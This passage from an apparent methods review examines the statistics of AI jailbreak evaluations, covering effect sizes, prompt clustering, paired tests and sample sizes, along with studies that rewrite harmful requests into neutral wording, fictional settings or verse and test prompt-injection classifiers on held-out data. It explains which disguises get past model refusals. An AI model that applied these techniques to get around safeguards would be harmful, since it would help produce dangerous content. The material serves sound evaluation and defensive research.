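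### Four measures of size

The difference in percentage points is the easiest measure to understand. For every 100 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-8b complied with about 83 more of the new kind than of the AdvBench kind.

The odds ratio compares the odds of compliance, which are 59 to 1 for the new scenarios and 9 to 50 for AdvBench, so the ratio is (59 × 50)/(1 × 9), or 328. This estimate is imprecise. If Qwen3-8b had refused one more scenario, the odds ratio would have fallen by about half, to 161, while the gap would have shrunk by less than 2 points. The usual 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 40 to 2,700.

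Cramér's V measures how closely the outcome is tied to the set a prompt comes from. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the set completely determines the outcome. For a two-by-two table,

V = √(χ²/N)

where N is the total number of prompts. Wedd's 0.82 uses the Yates-corrected chi-square, and the usual uncorrected version gives 0.84. V also depends on how many prompts are in each set, which makes it awkward for comparing studies.

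Cohen's h puts both rates on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

For Qwen3-8b, h is 2.08, out of a maximum of 3.14. A rise from 45% to 55% gives an h of 0.20, but a rise from 1% to 11% gives 0.48. This extra weight suits safety tests, where the second rise is usually more alarming. Young reports an h of 1.30 for Qwen3Guard's 57.2-point drop in accuracy and counts any h of 0.5 or more as large. That label is of little use here because it applies to the Qwen3-8b and Qwen3Guard results and to many much smaller gaps.

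The table gives all four measures for the three models that Wedd tested on both sets. For Trinity, it uses the higher of the two published rates. The last two rows divide Qwen3-8b's value by each of the other two models' values.

| | Gap | Odds ratio | Cramér's V | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 83.1 points | 328 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| Trinity Large Preview | 51.5 points | 12.8 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
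| Nemotron-3-nano | 33.3 points | 4.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8b ÷ Trinity | 1.6 | 26 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8b ÷ Nemotron | 2.5 | 76 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Wedd's ratio of 2.7 is for Cramér's V and depends on the Yates correction, which shrinks V more for Nemotron because its sample is smaller. Without the correction, the ratio is 2.5, the same as the ratio of the gaps. Wedd also gives 2.5 for Trinity, but the correct figure is 1.6.

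### Comparing the gaps of two models

Wedd argues that Qwen3-8b memorised AdvBench, citing a gap much larger than Nemotron's. The tests above don't address that claim. Nemotron complied with 46 of 60 new scenarios and 13 of 30 AdvBench requests, which is also a significant gap (χ² = 8.4, p = 0.004). Two gaps can both be significant whether or not they differ from each other, so the difference between them needs a separate test.

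The two gaps differ by 83.1 − 33.3 = 49.7 points, allowing for rounding. To get the standard error of that difference, one adds p(1 − p)/n for all four groups and takes the square root:

√(0.0003 + 0.0022 + 0.0030 + 0.0082) = 0.117

The standard error is thus 11.7 points. Dividing 49.7 by 11.7 gives z = 4.3, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the difference is 27 to 73 points, so Qwen3-8b's gap is clearly larger, though how much larger is uncertain.

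Percentage points have a drawback in this comparison, which is that they run into a ceiling. Since Nemotron complied with 43.3% of the AdvBench requests, its gap could not have exceeded 56.7 points whatever it did with the new scenarios. Qwen3-8b had room for 84.7. The logarithm of the odds ratio has no such limit, so it is worth repeating the test on that scale. The standard error of a log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of 1 divided by each of the four counts:

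| | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 5.79 | 1.07 |
| Nemotron-3-nano | 1.46 | 0.48 |
| Difference | 4.33 | 1.17 |

The z value is now 3.7. The evidence is slightly weaker than on the percentage scale, mainly because Qwen3-8b's single refusal makes its log odds ratio very uncertain. The conclusion is the same. Statisticians call this a test of interaction, and a logistic regression that includes both models and both sets of prompts would give the same answer.

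Qwen3-8b's gap is 31.6 points larger than Trinity's, with a standard error of 10.9, giving z = 2.9, or 2.7 on the log-odds scale. Trinity's own gap is 18 points larger than Nemotron's, but the standard error of that difference is 14 points, so it could easily be chance. The data therefore give no good reason to prefer either model as the baseline. Allowing for both the choice of baseline and sampling error, Qwen3-8b's gap exceeds the baseline's by anywhere from about 10 to about 73 points.

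### Sixty prompts in six families

All of these calculations treat the sixty new scenarios as separate trials. But they come in six families of ten, and scenarios that rely on the same trick are likely to succeed or fail together. The design effect shows how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of prompts per family, and r measures how alike the outcomes within a family are. r is 0 if outcomes within a family are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all prompts in a family have the same outcome. With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. Sixty prompts then count as about sixteen independent ones (60/3.7), and standard errors are almost twice as large.

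The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but it has some support. Miller measured the effect of grouping on MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions that each appear in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies an r of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, it made the standard error three times as large. Attack prompts may be more or less alike than translated questions, so these figures are only rough guides.

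Wedd's data can't settle the matter. Only one of Qwen3-8b's sixty outcomes was a refusal, so they could hardly show any clustering, and the standard estimate of r for them is zero. Nemotron and Trinity refused more often, so their results would be more informative, but Wedd gives counts by family only for Qwen3-8b.

If r is 0.3 for all three models, the range for Qwen3-8b's compliance with new scenarios widens from 91–99.7% to about 78–100%. The z value falls from 4.3 to 3.3 for the comparison with Nemotron and from 2.9 to 2.4 for the comparison with Trinity. The AdvBench sample also contains near-duplicates, so its 59 requests may provide less information than 59 distinct requests would.

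The same problem arises when testers send one harmful goal in several disguises. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates as shares of attempts, so a goal disguised in six ways can add six results to the total. An error bar that treats those six as independent will be too narrow, and the natural remedy is to group the results by goal.

Writing more scenarios for the same six families would help only a little. As m grows, the number of independent prompts approaches a limit of 6/r, which is 20 when r is 0.3. Near that limit, only new families add much.

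For a claim about attack families in general, the sample size is six. If Wedd had drawn the six at random from all possible families, and each counted as one success, the Wilson interval would be 61% to 100%. But nobody has a list of all possible families to draw from. Wedd designed these six, all for robots and other machines, and presumably expected them to work, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that selection.

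### Hierarchical models and current guidance

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle grouped data. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, starts by separating two things a score might measure: performance on the particular questions in a benchmark and performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the second needs wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are a sample of that population. A difference between two models can therefore be significant on the benchmark but not across the wider population.

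Both are useful in safety testing. A developer who wants to know whether a patch changed the responses to sixty known prompts needs only the first. Wedd's claim that Qwen3-8b fails to recognise new attacks concerns the second, and arguably a third level, since it extends to attack families that nobody has tried.

A hierarchical model can represent these levels directly. For Wedd's data it might be

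log-odds of compliance = model + prompt set + (model × prompt set) + family + prompt

The term in brackets measures how much the gap differs between models. The family and prompt terms vary at random around zero, and the analysis estimates how widely. It also pulls each family's estimate partway towards the overall average, more strongly when the family has few prompts. An observed rate of ten out of ten therefore gives an estimate that is high but below 100%.

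*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models. It argues that methods that ignore grouping exaggerate effects, and that hierarchical models stay reliable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. In safety research, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a simpler version with a random term for each prompt, because each prompt appears under several test conditions. It reports odds ratios with 95% intervals.

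Miller instead keeps the ordinary average and enlarges its standard error according to how strongly results within each group agree. That works with hundreds of groups, as in MGSM. In Bowyer and colleagues' small simulated tests, the adjusted intervals still contained the true rate less often than they should, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most detailed advice for tests with fewer than 100 prompts. It recommends Wilson intervals for single rates and warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data and were too narrow in nearly all of Arawjo's simulations. For the difference between two rates on the same prompts, a formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues favour.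 Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would produce none for any of Wedd's families separately.

Luettgau and colleagues are more optimistic about samples of that size, because their models estimate each group partly from data on the other groups. Six families provide little data for this, though. The model has to estimate how much families vary using only six values, five of which are identical for Qwen3-8b, so the result will depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

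Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### When the prompts come in pairs

Sometimes the same prompts appear on both sides of a comparison, for example when two models answer the same questions or when a tester sends each request with and without a disguise. An ordinary chi-square test ignores the pairing. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two sides disagree:

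χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of prompts that succeed only on the first side, and c is the number that succeed only on the second. Prompts that succeed on both sides or fail on both drop out because they don't show which side is weaker.

Wedd's AdvBench requests have no counterparts among the new scenarios, so McNemar's test can't assess the 83-point gap. It can compare Qwen3-8b with Nemotron on the new scenarios alone, because both models received all sixty. Qwen3-8b refused one and Nemotron refused fourteen. If Nemotron also refused the one that Qwen3-8b did, then b = 13 and c = 0, and χ² is 13.0. Otherwise b = 14 and c = 1, and χ² is 11.3. Either way the p-value is below 0.001, though this calculation ignores the grouping into families.

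The totals are not always so informative. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences on 100 jailbreak prompts and used unpaired tests, although most of the comparisons were between results on the same prompts. One defence, which scrambles some of a prompt's characters, appeared to raise the attack success rate against Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. An unpaired test on those totals gives p = 0.03.

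A paired test could give a very different result. If 14 prompts changed from failure to success and none changed back, McNemar's p-value would be 0.0002. If the two sets of successful prompts did not overlap, it would be about 0.08. Determining whether the defence backfired therefore requires the outcome for each prompt.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Pratap and colleagues compared five defences with the undefended baseline on six models, which makes thirty comparisons. If no defence had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 79% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that they do not adjust for this and call their list of above-baseline results descriptive.

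The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For thirty comparisons the threshold becomes 0.0017, and the unpaired result for Phi-4 is no longer significant. Young compares all 45 pairs of ten guard models and uses a threshold of 0.0011.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the comparisons share the same prompts, because their errors then tend to be correlated. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, or the Romano–Wolf procedure for tests with at least 30 items, both of which miss fewer real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones, rather than the chance of having any. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applies this method to the main tests and labels the rest as exploratory.

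Wedd's comparison covers three models, which gives three pairs of gaps and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.017. Qwen3-8b's gap is significantly larger than Nemotron's at that threshold, with or without the allowance for families. The difference between Qwen3-8b's gap and Trinity's has a p-value of 0.004 without the allowance and about 0.017 with it, which is right at the threshold.

### How many prompts a test needs

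Sixty prompts were plenty to detect a gap of 83 points. Most differences that a developer would care about are smaller. The number of independent prompts needed on each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To distinguish an attack success rate of 15% from one of 25%, a tester needs about 250 prompts in each set. With 60 prompts in each set and a rate of 15% on the public prompts, the rate on the new prompts would have to be about 37% for the test to have 80% power.

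These numbers rise when prompts are grouped into families. If the 250 prompts came in families of ten with an r of 0.3, the tester would need about 920 prompts on each side, or 92 families. No study of new attack families comes close to that, so small gaps in such studies will often be indistinguishable from zero.

Pairing reduces the number of requests needed. Suppose a tester sends each request both plainly and in disguise, and 12% of requests succeed only in disguise while 2% succeed only when plain. The difference in success rates is again 10 points, but about 110 requests are enough to detect it if the requests are independent.

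Comparing two gaps requires the most responses. If all the rates are around 20%, detecting a 10-point difference between two models' gaps takes about 500 prompts in each of the four groups, or 2,000 responses in total. Detecting a single gap of that size takes about 500 responses in total.

Testers can also send each prompt several times and average the results. Miller points out that this reduces the error from randomness in a model's responses, but not the error from the choice of prompts. In his example with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repeats would reduce it only slightly. Counting the 1,980 answers as separate questions would also understate the error, because answers to the same question are not independent, just as sixty prompts in six families are not sixty independent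 trials.

### What a p-value leaves open

The tests rule out luck as the main reason for Qwen3-8b's gap, but the p-value would be the same whether the cause was memorised prompts, an unfamiliar topic or a better disguise. If Wedd had used ten times as many prompts of both kinds and found the same rates, chi-square would have risen to more than 800, but we still couldn't tell from it which of the three was the cause.

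The difference between the models' gaps has the same limitation. Qwen3-8b's gap is 50 points larger than Nemotron's: 28 points arise because Qwen3-8b refused more of the AdvBench requests, and 22 because it refused fewer of the new scenarios. Either memorising AdvBench or better training on blunt requests in general would explain the 28 points. The other 22 need a different explanation, because memorising AdvBench gives a model no obvious reason to comply more often with scenarios about robots.

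If chance alone decides which prompts become public, as in MLCommons's split, a gap between public and unpublished prompts can come only from exposure or chance. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so it can be evidence that exposure caused the gap.

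## Experiments that keep the harmful request and change its form

AdvBench requests and new scenarios about robots differ in topic, length and disguise. A paired experiment keeps the topic fixed by sending the same harmful request in two forms, usually plain words and a rewritten version. If a model refuses a direct request for help with tax fraud but helps when the request is reworded, the topic can't explain the difference.

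This design controls only for what the rewriting leaves unchanged. The new version may be vaguer or milder than the original, and a model that answers a milder request hasn't necessarily failed. The new wording is also less familiar, so a model that had memorised the public wording would show the same gap between the two versions as one that reacts to alarming words.

Two studies from 2026 use this design. Mean attack success rates rose by 69 to 85 percentage points in one, while unsafe responses rose by less than 8 percentage points in the other.

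### Repetition in AdvBench

Golchin and Wetter (2026) report the larger effect in *Intent Laundering*. They first listed the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that surface cues dominate. Some cues, such as "steal", sound harmful by themselves, while others, such as a phrase about not getting caught, sound harmful only in context. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write so openly. That is plausible, but they compare the benchmarks only with school mathematics problems, not with harmful requests from real users.

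To measure repetition, they turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to others in the set, and at 0.99 over 11% still were. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

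Format probably explains part of the contrast with GSM8K, because AdvBench requests are short commands that often open the same way, while each mathematics problem has its own names and numbers. But AdvBench does contain real duplicates. After Golchin and Wetter merged requests with similarity above 0.9, 207 remained.

Golchin and Wetter argue that repetition inflates safety results, because a model that refuses one request will refuse its near-copies too. That follows only if the repeated requests are easier to refuse than the rest. They ran models on only the 207 merged requests, not all 520, so we can't tell from their results whether this is true. Repetition certainly makes the test smaller than it looks. If near-copies always succeed or fail together, an error bar calculated as if all 520 requests were independent should be at least 1.6 times as wide.

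### Removing the surface cues

Golchin and Wetter then had a language model, GPT-5.1, rewrite each request once. It replaced alarming expressions with neutral or descriptive ones and moved the request from the real world into an invented setting. They instructed it to keep the harmful aim and all relevant details. They sent the original and rewritten requests to ten models. The table gives the mean attack success rates.

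| Benchmark | Requests | Plain | Rewritten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 83.7 points |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 68.6 points |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 84.5 points |

Every model's attack success rate rose sharply on the rewritten requests. The lowest was 70.5%, for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench. GPT-4o complied with 1 of the 200 plain HarmBench requests and 178 of the rewritten ones, so at least 177 requests changed from failure to success, which is too many to be due to chance.

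Golchin and Wetter developed the rewriting on AdvBench and HarmBench, and it worked just as well on StrongREJECT. The effect is therefore not limited to the first two benchmarks, although all three consist mainly of direct requests. StrongREJECT's success rate for plain requests is low partly because its creators kept only requests that the main commercial models refused.

Golchin and Wetter conclude from these results that surface cues drive most refusals. But their rewriting both removed alarming words and added a fictional setting, which is a well-known way to disguise a request. They did not test the two changes separately, so the gap reflects their combined effect.

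### Whether the rewritten requests kept their meaning

GPT-5.1 was also the judge. It rated each answer to a rewritten request on two five-point scales, one for harm and one for how well the details would apply in the real world. An attack counted as a success only if the answer was in the top three grades on both. To check that the rewritten requests kept the original intent, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-4o write down the harmful aim of each original request. They told the judge to rate an answer as safer if it no longer served that aim.

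An answer to a plain request needed only a harmful rating to count as a successful attack, while an answer to a rewritten request also had to be rated practical. The extra requirement made little difference, because GPT-5.1 rated at least 98% of the unsafe answers practical on every benchmark, averaged over the models. This high rate may mean that the answers were good or that the judge was lenient.

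Three human experts rated 100 of the responses. Their majority verdict matched the judge's for 90% of the responses on harm and 94% on practicality. Golchin and Wetter indicate that most responses belonged in one category, which makes high agreement easier to reach. For example, if the experts had considered 88 of the 100 responses unsafe, a judge that called every response unsafe would have agreed with them on 88.

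The experts also disagreed with each other. On average, two experts agreed 82.00% of the time about harm and 77.33% about practicality. With three raters and two categories, this means they split two to one on 27 responses for harm and 34 for practicality. They evidently found it hard to judge whether an answer about an invented world would work in the real one.

Judge errors of the measured size are still far too small to explain the gap. If the judge had wrongly counted a harmless answer as unsafe in all ten disagreements about harm, the mean attack success rate on AdvBench would fall from about 88% to about 78%.

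A mistake shared by the rewriter and the judge is harder to rule out. If GPT-5.1 left out something essential when it rewrote a request, it might also miss the omission when it graded the answer. The experts rated the responses but did not separately assess the rewritten requests. One check would be to ask people who haven't seen the originals to read the rewritten requests and state what each one asks for. Another useful control would be to rewrite harmless requests the same way and count how many answers the judge labels unsafe.

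An invented setting could make a request milder, so that answering is reasonable, or it could lead the model to leave out whatever would make the answer useful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), one of the papers on the second effect, measures it using questions with known answers. The tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak succeeds. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

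This loss can be small for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that, across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks, more capable models lost less accuracy. A jailbroken model typically did about as well as a model one or two tiers below it that had not been jailbroken. But answering a disguised benchmark question is a different task from giving advice about a fictional place that also works in a real one.

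*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that judges overestimate success because disguised requests often draw answers that contain harmful material but no longer match the original aim. It sorts responses into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and real successes. Golchin and Wetter's scales should catch most of the irrelevant and unhelpful answers, but they are less suited to catching incorrect ones, since an answer can look practical and be wrong.

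### Changing only the words, or only the style

If surface cues were the main cause, removing them without an invented setting should also have a large effect. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested a minimal version of this on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. It replaced one alarming word in each refused harmful request with a synonym that has no harmful association. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, but the harmfulness of the responses, as scored by a guard model, rose by at most 0.04. Most of the requests that were no longer refused therefore did not produce harmful answers, and counting only refusals would have overstated the danger.

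Zhang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, adding an unrelated alarming word to harmful requests. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. Single words clearly influence refusal, but replacing one has a far smaller effect than Golchin and Wetter's full rewriting. The two results are compatible because Golchin and Wetter removed many cues at once and tested mostly larger models.

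Zhang and colleagues found no suitable synonym for the alarming word in a quarter of the harmful requests, because that word was the name of the harm itself. Any rewriting of those requests has to rely on descriptions or a change of setting, and they are the hardest to rewrite with confidence that the meaning survived. Even for the synonyms the team did use, only two language models, and no people, checked the meaning.

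*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) gives surface cues a smaller role. One small model refused all the AdvBench requests in the test, whether or not they contained trigger words. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, with alarming words causing some extra refusals of harmless requests. But because the model refused every request with trigger words, the test could have shown an effect of those words only if the model had refused fewer of the requests without them. The AdvBench requests without trigger words also still state their purpose openly, unlike Golchin and Wetter's versions.

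In an earlier study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn 1,200 AILuminate requests into verse. Across 25 models, the mean rate of unsafe responses rose from 8.08% to 43.07%. The researchers discarded poems that no longer fit their original category of harm, which were fewer than 1% of the total. However, a poem can stay in its category and still ask for something less specific than the original request, and they acknowledge that turning requests into verse changes their meaning somewhat.

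The change varied widely between models. The share of unsafe responses rose from 8.81% to 76.71% for DeepSeek's chat model V3.1 and from 10.15% to 66.73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 1.10% to 6.14% for GPT-5. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 unsafe responses to about 7. This result would be hard to explain if Haiku's refusals depended mainly on the style of a request.

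### The MLCommons benchmark

In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (October 2025), Goel, Parrish and colleagues applied widely known attacks to requests from the AILuminate practice set. They graded the original and attacked requests with the same judge and rules, and called the difference in scores the resilience gap. For text-only systems, the gap was 19.8 points.

Version 1.0 followed in October 2026 with a more explicit procedure. Maple and colleagues again began with the practice set and ran it on 12 models. They kept requests that at least two models had answered unsafely, as evidence that the requests could elicit harmful answers. From these they shortlisted the 75 in each hazard category that the most models had answered safely, so that an attack would have safe answers to turn unsafe. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category, favouring short, clear requests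 that would be easy to transform. The eleven categories together gave the 264 seeds.

Maple and colleagues ranked open-weight chat models by recent downloads and chose at most one per company in each of two size classes. Eight models completed the test, three with up to 31 billion parameters and five with more. The benchmark included twelve attacks, but the researchers left one out of the analysis because the judge could not handle it.

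The judge is an ensemble of language models that rates each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimisation measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and enablement measures how much practical help it provides. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it still counts as unsafe.

The overall gap of 7.57 points came almost entirely from the three smaller models. Their mean gap was about 21 points, which implies that the five larger models had a mean gap of about zero.

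The gap between the plain and attacked rates was widest for the hazards that models handled best in plain form. For violent crime, only 3 of the 192 responses to plain requests were unsafe (1.56%), but the rate under attack was 16.67%. For indiscriminate weapons, the rate rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. Sexual content had the highest plain rate, 20.31%, and was the only hazard for which the rate fell under attack, to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack has the most refusals to overcome where models refuse most.

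All of the attacks were already known, and some are several years old. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, and they suggest that newer models may be less susceptible. MLCommons keeps the exact set secret, so outsiders can't check which attacks a developer might have trained against. A model with a small gap on this benchmark could still have a large gap on a new family of attacks.

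The models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed between version 0.5 and version 1.0, so the fall from 19.8 to 7.57 points is not evidence of progress.

### Why three models did better under attack

The three models with negative resilience gaps were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues can't tell which of their possible explanations is right, but some fit the results better than others.

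A model might fail to understand the disguised request and give a harmless answer by accident. This is a known problem with encoded prompts, which weaker models often can't read. But it doesn't explain these results well, because all three models are in the larger class. The smaller models, which should have more trouble with a complicated disguise, had large positive gaps.

The judge might also pass a harmful reply as safe because it can't decode the reply. Some attacks lead a model to answer in code or in an odd format, and capable models are more likely to produce such answers, so this error would favour them. The pipeline includes a decoding step to prevent it, but the judge still did so badly on one attack that Maple and colleagues left it out.

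Genuine robustness is another possible explanation, though it would more naturally produce a gap of zero, because a model that responded only to a request's purpose would treat both forms alike. To do better under attack, the model would need another reason to refuse disguised requests, such as having learned what jailbreaks look like. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would test this, because a model that recognises jailbreaks by their form would refuse those too. Maple and colleagues say they may separate the two kinds of refusal in future work.

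The choice of seeds may also contribute. Every seed had drawn unsafe answers from at least two models in its plain form, and disguising a request can raise its success rate less if it already gets through. Sexual content, with its high plain rate and negative gap, fits this pattern. For individual models, a slightly negative gap could also be sampling error. Each plain rate is based on 264 responses, so a rate of 11% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points.

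The drop in Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate in the verse study is too large to be explained by chance, since McNemar's test gives p < 0.001 for every possible pairing of the outcomes. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may miss the harmful meaning of a poem, or may refuse by default when the input is unusual. Either behavior would make a model look safer even if it were no better at recognizing harm.

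### Why the two studies differ so much

The HarmBench results are the fairest part of Golchin and Wetter's study to compare with the MLCommons results, because the success rates for plain requests are nearly the same. The verse study falls between the two.

| | Golchin and Wetter, HarmBench | Bisconti and colleagues | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 1,200 | 264 |
| Models | 10 | 25 | 8, all open-weight |
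| Change of form | Neutral wording and invented setting | Verse | Eleven known attacks |
| Judge | GPT-5.1 | Majority of three open models | Ensemble with two rating scales |
| Plain rate | 10.55% | 8.08% | 11.08% |
| Rate after the change | 79.10% | 43.07% | 18.65% |
| Gap | 68.6 points | 35.0 points | 7.6 points |

The requests are unlikely to be the main reason MLCommons found a smaller gap. Bisconti and colleagues also used AILuminate requests and found a gap more than four times as large, so AILuminate requests in general are not resistant to a change of form.

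The choice of models explains more. MLCommons's five larger models had almost no gap on average, and most of them are newer than the models in Golchin and Wetter's study. One of the five, GPT-OSS 120B, had a small gap in both the verse study (8.1 points) and the MLCommons test (3.3 points). Golchin and Wetter also switched reasoning off or kept it low in several models. That may have raised the attack success rates, since in the verse study Kimi K2 had a gap of 58 points, while its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a gap of 34.

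But the choice of models can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen 2.5 7B appears in both studies. Its attack success rate on HarmBench rose by 59.5 points after Golchin and Wetter's rewriting, while the mean gap for MLCommons's three smaller models, including Qwen, was about 21 points. If anything, the MLCommons design favored attacks on Qwen, since one attack used Qwen to generate prompts and MLCommons tuned the attacks on three models that included it. Newer models can be vulnerable to the rewriting too. GLM 5.1, released in 2026, complied with 70.5% of the rewritten HarmBench requests.

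Differences between the attacks are probably the largest factor. In the MLCommons test, which used the same models and judge throughout, role-play and templates succeeded more than twice as often as encodings, text changes and blunt overrides. The average over all eleven attacks therefore understates the success rate of the better ones. Golchin and Wetter used a single method, in which a strong language model rewrote each request individually. MLCommons tuned its attacks on three older models, and those attacks may have transferred poorly to the larger ones. The attack it left out of the analysis was also the only one in its "content framing and deception" category, which may include Golchin and Wetter's rewriting.

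Differences between the judges could explain a good part of the rest. In the MLCommons rubric, an answer that treats a harmful act descriptively, as a story might, gets 1 out of 2 for legitimisation, and it is unsafe only if it also gives specific help that a person could act on. Golchin and Wetter's judge accepts details that would need reasonable adjustment before they applied to the real world. The two rules could therefore give different verdicts on the same answer about an invented society. The MLCommons judge also flagged 37.9% of the safe responses and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones in a sample labelled by people, and both kinds of error tend to shrink a gap.

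Neither team has published results that show how much the choice of judge matters. The simplest test would be to have the MLCommons judge score the answers that GPT-5.1 rated unsafe and practical. If it rated most of them safe, much of the difference between the studies would come from how they define harm. If it also rated them unsafe, the rewriting would be a much stronger attack than the average one in the MLCommons set.

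## Filters tested on attack types left out of their training

Young could only guess what data the guard models were trained on. Researchers who train a filter themselves know exactly, so they can leave one dataset or type of attack out of training and then test the filter on it. For comparison, they also use an ordinary random split, which puts prompts from every source into both the training and test sets.

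This design can also hold the difficulty of the attacks fixed. If a filter catches 95% of a dataset's attacks after training on similar prompts from that dataset, but 70% after training without them, harder attacks can't explain the drop.

### One dataset left out at a time

The most detailed study of this kind is Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). Fomin combined 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or tool outputs. The rest is harmless text, such as business emails and everyday instructions. Fomin merged two of the datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

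While a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fomin's main classifiers take the list from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message, multiply each number by a weight, and add up the results to get a score. Training sets the weights so that malicious prompts score higher than harmless ones.

Fomin mainly reports the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

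For the random split, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, dividing all the prompts into five random parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part had served as the test. The AUC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996 in this test and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Out of 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, the classifier would rank about 4 in the wrong order in the first test and 88 in the second.

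| Model supplying the activations | AUC, random split | AUC, whole datasets held out | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5, so one of the three numbers is slightly off.

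Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. The held-out AUC pools the scores of 17 classifiers, each trained on a different mix of data, so a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Pooling can therefore put prompts scored by different classifiers in the wrong order, even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well.

The results for single datasets don't have this problem. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without that dataset's prompts in training. Leaving them out lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, and by more than 16 points for four of the six. The gap is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on which dataset is left out.

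The detection rate also depends on which model's activations the classifier uses. When InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks that hide instructions in the output of software tools, was left out of training, the classifier caught 98.9% of its attacks using Llama-3.1-8B's activations and none using Qwen-3.5-2B's.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a filter works in practice, because the results also depend on the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) used a language model as a detector and set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. For attacks that hid instructions in documents to change the form of a model's output, the detector had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of them. It scored most attacks higher than most harmless documents, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold.

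### How a classifier can learn the source of a prompt

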